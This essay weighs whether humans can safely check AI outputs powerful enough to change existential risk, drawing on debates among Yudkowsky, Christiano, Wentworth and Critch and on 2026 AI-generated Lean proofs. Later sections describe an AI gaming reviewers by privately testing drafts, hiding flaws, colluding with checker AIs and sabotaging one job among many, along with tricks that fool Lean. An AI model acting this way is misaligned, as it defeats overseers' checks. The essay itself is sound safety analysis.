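# Verifiable and unverifiable AI outputs as candidates for pivotal use

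## What counts as pivotal, and what it means to check an output

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Many researchers who worry about this hope that AI itself can help, perhaps by doing research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), writing software that attackers cannot break, or advising governments on a treaty. But a misaligned AI, one that pursues other goals, could produce flawed work that looks good.

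One way around this problem is to rely only on work that people can check for themselves. A mathematician can confirm a proof she could never have found, but she can't do the same for advice on a crisis that will happen only once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that if an output is powerful enough to change humanity's prospects, people cannot safely check it first. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong. To judge between them, it helps to know what "pivotal" and "check" mean here, since both words mean more than they seem to.

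### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's term *pivotal act* goes back to a 2015 entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and alignment theory. The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* traces the term's wider use to conversations MIRI released in 2021. Its author suspects most people picked up the term from context without reading the entry.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". That horizon excludes most things people care about, including some very big ones, because their effects won't last that long, but it includes whether humanity survives the arrival of machines smarter than itself.

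The standard for a pivotal act is high. Potential pivotal acts include enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone without enhancement, uploading human researchers (scanning their brains and running them as software) at speeds closer to an AI's, and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, and neither does proving the Riemann hypothesis, making a billion dollars on the stock market, or developing a very expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart. Two borderline cases are a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120.

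Arbital doesn't count curing cancer as pivotal because a cure, though good, would leave the alignment problem unchanged. Yudkowsky objects that even if a cure made the world healthier, and therefore richer, calmer and better at handling AI, it would be one contribution among many and so would be unlikely to change the odds much by itself. Uploading fifty researchers is different because the uploads wouldn't exist without that one act. Each upload would run 10,000 times faster than normal and get through about 190 years of work in a calendar week.

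He also worries about motives. A funder who offers grants for "AI safety" will attract papers on how robotic cars affect truck drivers' jobs, because applicants know they can finish such papers. A determined applicant can always link unemployment to slower growth, then to hostile nations, then to an arms race, and under a loose definition the paper would qualify.

A card game shows roughly how large a change must be to count as pivotal. Someone deals from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are fatal, and the game ends at the first ace. Changing the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and dealing 1% more slowly isn't pivotal either.

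How much delay would count is less clear. Yudkowsky has said that even destroying every chip factory on Earth would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild them within a generation. One reply was that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within two years, ten extra years would be pivotal, since they would multiply the time left for alignment at least fivefold. This reply has force because the size of an action's effect depends on what would have happened without it, and people's forecasts about AI differ enormously.

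One of the non-pivotal events has since apparently happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Yudkowsky took it as grave news and called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. This is consistent with his list. The proof itself changes little about the risk, while a system able to find it may be able to do a great deal else. (Or it may not: Understanding AI also raises the possibility that this kind of skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code.)

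When Yudkowsky argues about strategy, he usually means something narrower by "pivotal act" than the billion-year definition. He argues that whoever first has a powerful AI must use it for one large task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is melting all the GPUs, the processors that AI systems run on. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power such a task would need. A *pivotal weak act* would do the same job with an AI too weak to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky says none exists.

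### From one act to many contributions

Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the risk through several contributions, none of which has to be decisive alone. They can advance alignment research, show convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

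The alignment researcher Andrew Critch, in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguishes an outcome from the process that produces it. Several states and companies could each install part of a defence against rogue AI, and together achieve what a single lab would otherwise have to impose. Critch admits that this takes a lot of coordination, and he doesn't predict that it will succeed. He prefers it because a lab that intends to act alone would frighten its rivals into racing. A reply to Critch objects that safety-conscious projects will already be slower than careless ones, and that any unnecessary step could use up the time they need.

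A *pivotal use* of AI, defined broadly enough for both camps, is one that changes the outcome for existential risk by a large amount, whether through one act or many contributions. Requiring the total change to be large excludes the truck-driver papers, which this broader definition might otherwise readmit. A single alignment result need not change the odds much, but the results that AI systems produce must do so together, and by more than people would have managed without them.

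### Why checking can be easier than finding

The number 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding them by trying one prime after another takes more than ten million divisions. Anyone who has the answer, 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, can check it with one long multiplication on paper. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a malicious AI.

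Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, formalizes this gap. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can confirm a "yes" that quickly when given the right evidence, such as a pair of factors. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

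Beliefs about exactly how hard it is to find a solution deserve some caution. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain computations must be. It is stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and researchers had long assumed it was true. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company released the model's output so that experts could start working out what it means. Even if the disproof stands, P and NP may still differ.

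Outside mathematics, the difference between the effort of producing an output and the effort of checking it varies a lot. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei puts sudoku at one end of the range because it is slow to solve but trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A claim that everyone should eat only bison and broccoli takes a moment to write and years to test. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing good test cases before they look at any code.

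Wei's example of a website like Instagram, which he says any layperson can quickly verify works, needs a qualification. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the code also leaks passwords, and the leak is what matters if the programmer is an AI that nobody has reason to trust. A *checkable output* is therefore one for which people can establish the properties that bear on the decision, with acceptable effort, before relying on it and without trusting the AI that made it.

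### Five ways of checking

In a **formal proof**, every step follows from axioms by fixed rules, so a proof assistant (a program such as Lean) can check the whole proof mechanically. This establishes, before anyone uses the result, that a statement holds in every case it covers. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, a group of independent mathematicians had run several Lean proof-checkers over it, and none of them had to read it all. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to make sure that this statement matches the real problem. For a program or a device, that statement is a formal specification of what it must do.

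**Testing** an output means running it on chosen inputs and looking at the results. People can do this before they rely on the output, often with little effort, but they learn only about the inputs they tried. For example, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes a 2021 paper in which Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer that the Riemann hypothesis holds for trillions of the points it concerns. There are infinitely many such points, so the question stayed open.

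Even a finite problem can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A 64-bit adder, a circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers, has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

A proof covers every pair, and for the simplest design it is short. The circuit is a row of 64 identical stages. Stage *i* takes one digit from each number, a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub>, plus a carry c<sub>i</sub> from the stage before, and produces a sum digit s<sub>i</sub> and a new carry c<sub>i+1</sub>. It works correctly if

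a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> + 2c<sub>i+1</sub>

Three binary inputs have only eight combinations, so anyone can check this equation by hand. Now multiply the equation for stage *i* by 2<sup>i</sup> and add up all 64 of them. Every carry between two stages appears once on each side and cancels. With no carry coming in at the start, what remains is

A + B = S + 2<sup>64</sup>c<sub>64</sub>

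where A and B are the two inputs, S is the 64-digit output and c<sub>64</sub> is the final carry. That is the definition of correct addition. Eight cases and some algebra have done what 10<sup>22</sup> years of testing would do.

Testing is still useful. If n independent random tests turn up no failure, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. This is often good enough for accidental faults, provided that the inputs in real use resemble those tested, but random tests can easily miss sabotage. If a designer has made the adder give a wrong answer for exactly one pair, a year of random tests at a billion a second would have about a 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of hitting that pair.

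**Physical experiment.** The proof above is about a circuit diagram. A chip built from that diagram may have a manufacturing flaw or fail when it gets hot, and somebody has to switch it on to find out. Experiments establish how a real object behaved under the conditions of the trial, including effects that no one thought to write into a specification. They can come before general use, but only after somebody has built the object. This hardly matters for a bridge component, but if a device could do great harm the first time it runs, testing it already counts as using it.

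**Expert judgement.** Experts can read a design or an argument before anyone acts on it. Their approval means that informed people found no fault, so its value depends on how well they can spot the faults that matter. For example, OpenAI claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the actual problem and said on 10 November 2026 that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. They could vouch for the match without following the argument because software had checked the logic.

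Human comparison of this kind also catches errors that the software cannot. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code still reflects a valid solution. Experts checking a plan for an unprecedented situation cannot divide the work with software in this way. We would want to know their false acceptance rate, the share of bad outputs that pass the check, but there is no track record from which to estimate it when nobody has made that kind of judgement before.

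People can **wait for results** by following the advice and seeing what happens. This is often the most direct evidence about what they care about, as with the diet, but it arrives after they have relied on the output. That can be fine for repeated decisions, since early results inform later decisions. For a one-time decision, the result comes too late to serve as a check, and even then people may argue about whether the advice or luck produced it.

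### The disputed cell

Some outputs are partly checkable and some uses are only arguably pivotal, so the boundaries in this table are softer than they look.

| | Checkable before use | Mostly uncheckable before use |
|---|---|---|
| **Pivotal** | ? | A plan that prevents all hostile superintelligences by steps people cannot follow |
| **Not pivotal** | The factors of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1; a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A novel diet |

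An extreme case from Arbital shows why the question mark is hard to replace. An untrusted AI is sealed off so that it can only output formal proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. Software checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This output is about as checkable as anything could be, but Arbital sees no obvious way to save the world with it, though someone may yet think of one. Yudkowsky holds that the same is true of every checkable output, which would leave the cell with the question mark empty. Christiano disagrees, replying that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every domain of research and development.

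## The argument that no checkable output is pivotal, and the replies

Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving that cell empty come from *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of arguments for expecting disaster that he published in 2022. Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* partly in response to it. Points 28 to 30 of the list deal with checking, and together they amount to this:

1. If people cannot carry out a pivotal act today, an AI that can do so must know something about the world that they don't. At the very least, it knows that a particular series of actions leads to the result they want.
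2. People who lack that knowledge cannot work out all the results of those actions.
3. So no pivotal output exists that people can check first and then safely use.

To support the second step, Yudkowsky argues that if you can foresee every effect of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than people in that domain. He reasons that you couldn't be sure of foreseeing every effect even if the plan came from a person as intelligent as you who was trying to fool you.

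The first step of the argument leaves out the amount of labour a task takes. Some tasks are beyond people today only because they would take too many people too long, and an AI that did the work faster wouldn't need to know anything its checkers don't. This gap matters only if some task of that kind is pivotal.

The second step requires more knowledge than people need. Nobody knows every result of even an ordinary action, such as buying a kettle. People need to know only that none of a powerful output's results is catastrophic, and they can sometimes establish that without checking each one, as in the proof about the 64-bit adder.

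### Not knowing an answer and not being able to check it

The argument also assumes that people can't check an answer they didn't already know. Factoring, as with 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, is a clear counterexample. The applied mathematician John Cook (2024) gives a much larger example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this. But if an AI supplied the two primes, the person who asked could confirm them in a split second.

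Yudkowsky can accept this example because his answer rests on point 29, where he says that a powerful AI's outputs go through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly know, before they have their consequences. The person in the example only wanted two primes that multiply to a given number, and a computer can check that without any knowledge of the real world. If the number protects a hostile government's messages, the primes are just as easy to check, but the check doesn't show whether reading those messages will prevent a war or start one.

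Point 29 applies to some outputs more than others, because people know some parts of the world much better than others. A working adder affects its surroundings through 65 output wires, and engineers know what those wires connect to. A new drug comes into contact with thousands of other molecules in the body, many of which nobody has studied in combination with it. Arbital's sealed-off prover is an extreme case on the safe side. Yudkowsky's example on the other side is a thirteenth-century reader who sees the design of an air conditioner and still can't tell why the air comes out cold.

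So the conclusion needs the extra premise that anything powerful enough to be pivotal must act through some part of the world that people understand too poorly to rule out disaster. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the AI's greater knowledge. It is a generalization about all pivotal outputs, including those nobody has thought of yet, so one counterexample would refute it.

### Christiano's appeal to research and development

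Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that his post mostly states disagreements without arguing for them, and here he relies on what research and development is like in practice. When a reader asked for examples, he gave several. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that he could never have had himself. Confirming that general relativity explains the known phenomena is much easier than coming up with it. It's far easier to tell whether somebody has built a good quantum computer than to build one, at least if you can run experiments on it. Christiano thinks the same is true in fields with less objective evidence, such as philosophy, particularly when authors have to give convincing reasons for their claims.

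Others who work on this problem share the intuition. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike notes that choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one. He allows some exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. Wei adds that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

This is good evidence that people benefit enormously from work they couldn't have done. It is weaker evidence about pivotal outputs, because people can usually find errors in ordinary research late without much harm. They test a quantum computer after building it, and if it is useless, they lose some money. Christiano himself says that a machine-learning paper often doesn't contain enough information to judge it, so readers need the code or an independent replication, and both take time. Mathematicians took eleven years to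 find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's accepted proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anybody, and the delay did no great harm.

### Programs that halt

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the intuition that verification is easier than generation comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that people who find it obvious tend to think of equations and passwords. Those are problems in NP, so their solutions are easy to check. These examples support only the much less impressive conclusion that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

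His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. It's easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. You can run a program to see if it stops, but if it's still running after a year, you don't know whether it needs another minute or will run forever.

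A commenter adds a neater example that reverses Cook's. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone who sees only the product will find it hard to confirm that it is a product of exactly two primes, because the obvious way to check is to factor it.

How hard an output is to check depends on what its author has to hand over. If the author supplies the two primes with the number, the check is easy again. Several commenters make the same complaint about the halting example, saying that whoever supplies the program should also supply a proof that it halts, and that the checker doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program and can reject one whose proof is too hard to follow.

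One commenter on Christiano's side of the argument illustrates this with a pile of sand. Suppose you ask for a pile more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches. Checking its height would take very precise instruments, and possibly some philosophy about what "tall" means, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts, you might get one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts when it finds one. Hardly anyone expects it to find one, and you can reject the program without settling whether the axioms are consistent.

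This reply refutes the halting example as an objection to delegating work. It works whenever the author can produce evidence that settles the matter and is short enough to check, but some claims have no such evidence. Another commenter's example is the claim that a plan contains no secretly encoded message that would end the world. Somebody could disprove the claim by pointing to a message, but confirming that there is none isn't easy, even with the whole plan available. Safety claims often have this form, since they are claims that nothing an output might do would be a disaster. A proof can sometimes cover every possibility, as it did for the adder, but only when people have a precise description of what the output can do.

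### Refrigerators, and the difference between "easier" and "easy"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth lists objects in his house, including a keyboard, a monitor, a refrigerator, a desk and some flip-flops. He claims that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them in the shop, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. For example, he has often sat at a desk with his neck at an awkward angle, adjusting to it without noticing, and only worked out that the chair and screen were forcing him into that position once his neck hurt.

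One reader replies that he can tell a water bottle is watertight and a pepper grinder grinds pepper, though he couldn't make either. Another says that Wentworth's refrigerator example shows at most that checking isn't *easy*, while Christiano's side claims that checking is *easier than producing*. The refrigerator's hidden flaws would count against that claim only if making a better refrigerator from scratch took less effort than noticing them.

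The distinction is correct, but it also limits what Christiano's claim can show. If a task would take people a thousand years and checking the result would take a hundred, checking is ten times easier but still no use to them. A checkable output, as defined earlier, needs a check that people can carry out in practice, which being easier than production doesn't guarantee. Christiano also needs the further claim that practical checks are common, which his experience in research suggests.

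A commenter accuses Wentworth of arguing from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are". Wentworth replies that if a system has even one property that is both necessary for human survival and hard to verify, people can't safely leave the work of aligning it to someone else. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notions of "human" and "dead" carry over to new situations the way people's do.

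This is a good answer to anyone who points to the bottle and the pepper grinder. Passing nine checks on separate properties doesn't make up for a tenth that nobody knows how to run. Wentworth illustrates the danger with a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each part has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the product works about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). When it fails, the worker who made one connector may be unable to find out whether his part was at fault.

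Another commenter questions whether verifying properties has to be all or nothing. People may find simple forms of deception in an AI, learn from them how more complicated forms arise, and change how they train the next one. A third participant guesses that this commenter thinks selecting against detectable deception has more than a 30% chance of being enough, and that Wentworth thinks it has less than a 5% chance. I wouldn't put much weight on these numbers, since they are one person's guesses about what others think.

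Christiano may not hold the view that Wentworth attributes to him. One commenter says that Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy, and that he considers it hard, when hiring, to tell whether someone is good at their job. Another notes that Christiano didn't reply to the post. Wentworth thinks the view he attributes to Christiano is almost certainly wrong, but he still sees a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work over to AI, though he doesn't expect that to work.

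### An author who wants to pass

Wentworth's more serious objection is that checking becomes hard when the check must work for *every* input, because an adversary can look for one on which it fails. He thinks that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

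The commenter with the pile of sand replies that under that rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. He also thinks people don't need to catch everything. Auditors miss a lot of fraud, but a meaningful chance of discovery is enough to make delegation worthwhile.

Whether it's enough depends on how many good outputs there are to begin with, and some arithmetic helps here. Suppose that an AI produces 10,000 candidate solutions, of which 1% are good, and that a check passes 90% of the good ones. Write *f* for the false acceptance rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of passed candidates that are good is

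(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × *f*)

With *f* at 5%, the check rejects 95% of bad candidates but still passes 495 of them, along with 90 good ones, so only 15% of the candidates that pass are good. With *f* at 0.01%, it passes about one bad candidate and the same 90 good ones, so 99% are good.

The formula also shows why it helps to reject doubtful cases. Even if the stricter check passes only 10% of the good candidates, it lets through ten good ones and about one bad one, so 91% of what passes is still good. Rejecting good work does far less harm than accepting bad work, as long as people can keep asking for more candidates.

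The assumption that only 1% of candidates are good matters as much as the check does. If 90% were good, the sloppy check with its 5% false acceptance rate would leave 99.4% of the passed ones good. The two camps seem to differ on this share, though they don't quite say so. Christiano expects that someone who tries hard to make hardware that people will find useful will typically succeed, and he thinks this is very probably true of alien minds too. Yudkowsky expects an AI powerful enough to matter to be pursuing something else by default.

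So far *f* has been an average over bad candidates, as if they were honest mistakes. An author who optimises against the check doesn't submit an average mistake. Suppose that the AI can predict the check well enough to try out bad drafts in private, and that each has an independent 0.01% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of *n* drafts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 63% for 10,000 drafts and over 99% for 50,000. If the AI submits only the bad drafts that it knows will pass, the effective false acceptance rate is close to 100%, whatever rate people measured beforehand. Of the 10,000 candidates, 9,900 bad ones and 90 good ones now get through. The share of good ones among them is 0.9%, slightly worse than before anyone checked.

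A clever author could do this with far fewer drafts by designing one to exploit a weakness it knows about. The author needn't be malicious, because training an AI on its reviewers' approval favours whatever gets approved, including work that looks good because of the reviewers' habitual errors. People therefore need to know whether the author can find *any* bad output that passes, rather than the average rate. With a correct proof-checker it can't, however many attempts it makes, as long as the statement is the one people meant, but nobody knows whether it can with a panel of experts.

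People can defend themselves to some extent by keeping parts of the check secret, or by choosing at random what to examine closely, so that the AI can't prepare for it. They can also get help from other AIs. The commenter on Christiano's side concedes that it's very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, because an attacker can hide a single flaw while the defender has to look everywhere. But once someone points out the hole, confirming it is usually easy. He looked at entries from a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly when someone showed it to them.

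Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they couldn't recognize even with help, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that none exist. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which he takes as a sign that an ordinary person may not be able to tell when one lawyer has exposed a hole in another's argument. Another commenter observes that jurors may be unreliable because they misunderstand or ignore the rules, not because they can't follow the arguments. The reply to Wentworth is that people can look for examples of intermediate difficulty, where a flaw takes ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, they can also settle an argument by carrying out the attack.

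This side of the exchange seems stronger to me on flaws the AI reports. But one reader describes a loop in which the AI names a problem, people fix it, and they ask again. At some point the AI says that nothing is wrong, and people can't check whether it has found every flaw or kept one back. A second AI helps only if the two don't cooperate, and Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently advanced systems would. For example, an AI that designs a device could offer the AI that checks it a share of whatever the two gain.

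A meaningful chance of catching sabotage gives more protection when there are many outputs. If people have a 20% chance of catching each act of sabotage, an AI that sabotages twenty pieces of work has about a 99% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 20% for an AI that sabotages only one. A deceptive AI might do nineteen jobs honestly and sabotage only the twentieth, so a good record would be reassuring only if people could keep any single job from mattering enough to make this worthwhile.

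### Doing without a single decisive act

Christiano thinks AI can greatly reduce the risk without any particular contribution being pivotal. If he is right, people may never have only one chance to judge an output on which everything depends.

Yudkowsky's objection is in points 5 and 7 of his list. Point 5 concerns systems that are safe because they are weak. He says that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. In point 7 he argues that there are no pivotal weak acts. The people building dangerous AI don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If those who want to stop them can't already do it, they need a system that can work out things they were nowhere near working out, and such a system isn't weak. Having GPT-4 explain science to people on Twitter might be nice,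 but it wouldn't stop anyone. He regards a checkable pivotal output as another kind of pivotal weak act, so his objection applies to it too.

This argument is fairly persuasive about single acts, although it rests partly on the fact that nobody has yet named a counterexample. It's less clear that it applies to many acts together. Many vaccinations can end an epidemic even though no single one does.

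In his seventh disagreement, Christiano says that AI systems will be able to generate ideas, spot problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. He grants that this doesn't remove the problem, since if people can't solve alignment, it isn't clear why AIs would. But he rejects the argument that self-improvement quickly leads to a lethal situation, because AI would be speeding up alignment research as well as the research that makes AI more powerful.

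How much AI's help matters depends on how much it speeds up alignment research relative to the rest of AI research. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs another twenty years of work and dangerous AI is ten years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in five years, and researchers have done ten years' worth of alignment work by then. That leaves them ten years' worth short, the same as without AI's help. To finish in time, they would need alignment research to go four times as fast while the rest of AI research only doubled. Christiano's point undercuts the idea that AI will start improving itself before it can help with anything else, but speeding up all AI research equally wouldn't be enough to solve alignment in time.

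Christiano's fifteenth disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how AI will come to do big projects. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could not safely learn to build nanotechnology (machines assembled molecule by molecule) through a million failed attempts, so it would have to learn on safe, cheap tasks and then make a large leap to the dangerous one. Christiano replies that early systems will probably train on smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops, and that developers will combine these abilities in large collaborative projects. He expects many of the participants to be human at first, and fewer as automation increases.

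Dividing a project into small tasks with quick results would make checking easier, because people could test such tasks many times and learn how often their checks fail. But it wouldn't make the finished project checkable. Wentworth's product with 100 parts can fail even if every part passes inspection, because inspections miss things and parts that work separately may not work together. People would still need to check how the parts fit together, which may require knowledge they don't have.

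Critch's *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a position between the two. He quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's point 7 but draws the opposite practical lesson. If getting a pivotal outcome from one actor takes such dangerous power, he argues, nobody should try to get it that way. He worries about the people inside a lab that tried, as well as about its rivals. The lab would need employees willing to violate property laws and national borders for the greater good, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might someday turn an AI against him.

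Critch envisions the shared defence against rogue AI as an "AI immune system". The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would be ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that this would be enough, since he wants to discuss how it might come about.

Yudkowsky doesn't grant Critch this assumption. In a comment under the post, he asks what "way more secure" means and whether it covers attacks that exploit physical faults in memory chips. He also asks who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He says he talked about burning all GPUs precisely to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's version sounds milder only because it's vague.

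He is right that the proposal is vague, and its parts differ widely in how well people could check them. Engineers can test a pulse device on a spare computer. Another commenter notes that people already know how to build single-purpose computers that are in effect unhackable, with fixed code, very limited inputs and duplicate hardware. The part that identifies which computers are running rogue AI can't be nearly so simple. A third commenter argues that it would have to take in data from machines that nobody trusts, process it in complicated ways and accept regular updates, all of which an attacker could exploit. Nobody has a precise definition of "rogue AI" to test it against, either. Dividing the work among twenty governments wouldn't make that component easier to verify.

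Critch's approach does offer time to learn from mistakes. He says that a process spread over many institutions can happen piece by piece. A country could install one part, see how it behaved for a year and tell the others. If the world has enough time, waiting for results could work as a check on this process, though it would be no use for a single irreversible act. Yudkowsky doesn't think the world has that long. He expects that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

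His sponge is a useful test for each contribution, even for someone who rejects the idea of a single pivotal act. If AI helps one company find an alignment method, and people verify that it works, the risk from that company goes down. The company that catches up six months later is just as dangerous as before unless it also uses the method or something prevents it from building the system.

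## Mathematical proofs

Formal proofs are about the easiest AI outputs to check, so they are a natural place to look for a checkable output that could be pivotal, if one exists. During 2026, AI systems proved several famous theorems, and mathematicians learned a good deal about how to check such proofs and how those checks can fail.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7. In a notation close to Lean's, the conjecture looks like this:

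```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  p > 1 ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem goldbach : ∀ n, n > 2 → 2 ∣ n →
  ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
```

The first two lines define a prime as a number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself. The last two state that for every even *n* greater than 2, there are primes *p* and *q* that add up to *n*. Anyone who claims to have proved this must supply the proof, which can be any length.

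Lean checks the proof in two stages. A large program translates the author's proof, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the translation one step at a time and rejects any step that doesn't follow, whoever wrote the proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about its business.

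Suppose someone mistypes the definition and writes `d ≤ p` instead of `d = p`. No divisor of a positive number is larger than the number itself, so every number greater than 1 now counts as prime. The theorem is then trivial to prove by letting *p* be 2 and *q* be *n* − 2. For 100, this gives 2 + 98. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the conclusion follows from the mistyped definition. But 98 isn't prime, so the theorem is not Goldbach's conjecture.

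People have to read a theorem's statement and all the definitions behind it, even if nobody reads the proof. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another treats 1 as a prime. Three of the tricks passed every automatic check, including a check by a separately written kernel, and only reading the definitions exposed them.

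This also happens outside demonstrations. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan looked into a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The claim relied on a formal statement of the problem from a public repository, which Skrivan remembered as mostly AI-generated and full of issues. He thought the formal statement was wrong.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share. Alpöge's proof is enormous, but it proves that existing one-line statement, so neither he nor Claude could choose a more convenient one.

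### Fooling the checker

Reading a theorem's statement isn't enough to trust its proof if the proof's author can trick the software that checks it. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bogus proof used a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a part at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

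The proof explicitly relied on Lean's compiler, so the kernel wasn't at fault. Lean can list every assumption a proof makes. For this proof it listed the compiler alongside Lean's three standard axioms, so anyone who checked the list would have had a warning.

In an earlier and more serious case, in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel itself. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. An independent kernel, nanoda, did check that part, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug, and the proof passed both kernels. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen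 a report of nanoda's bug.

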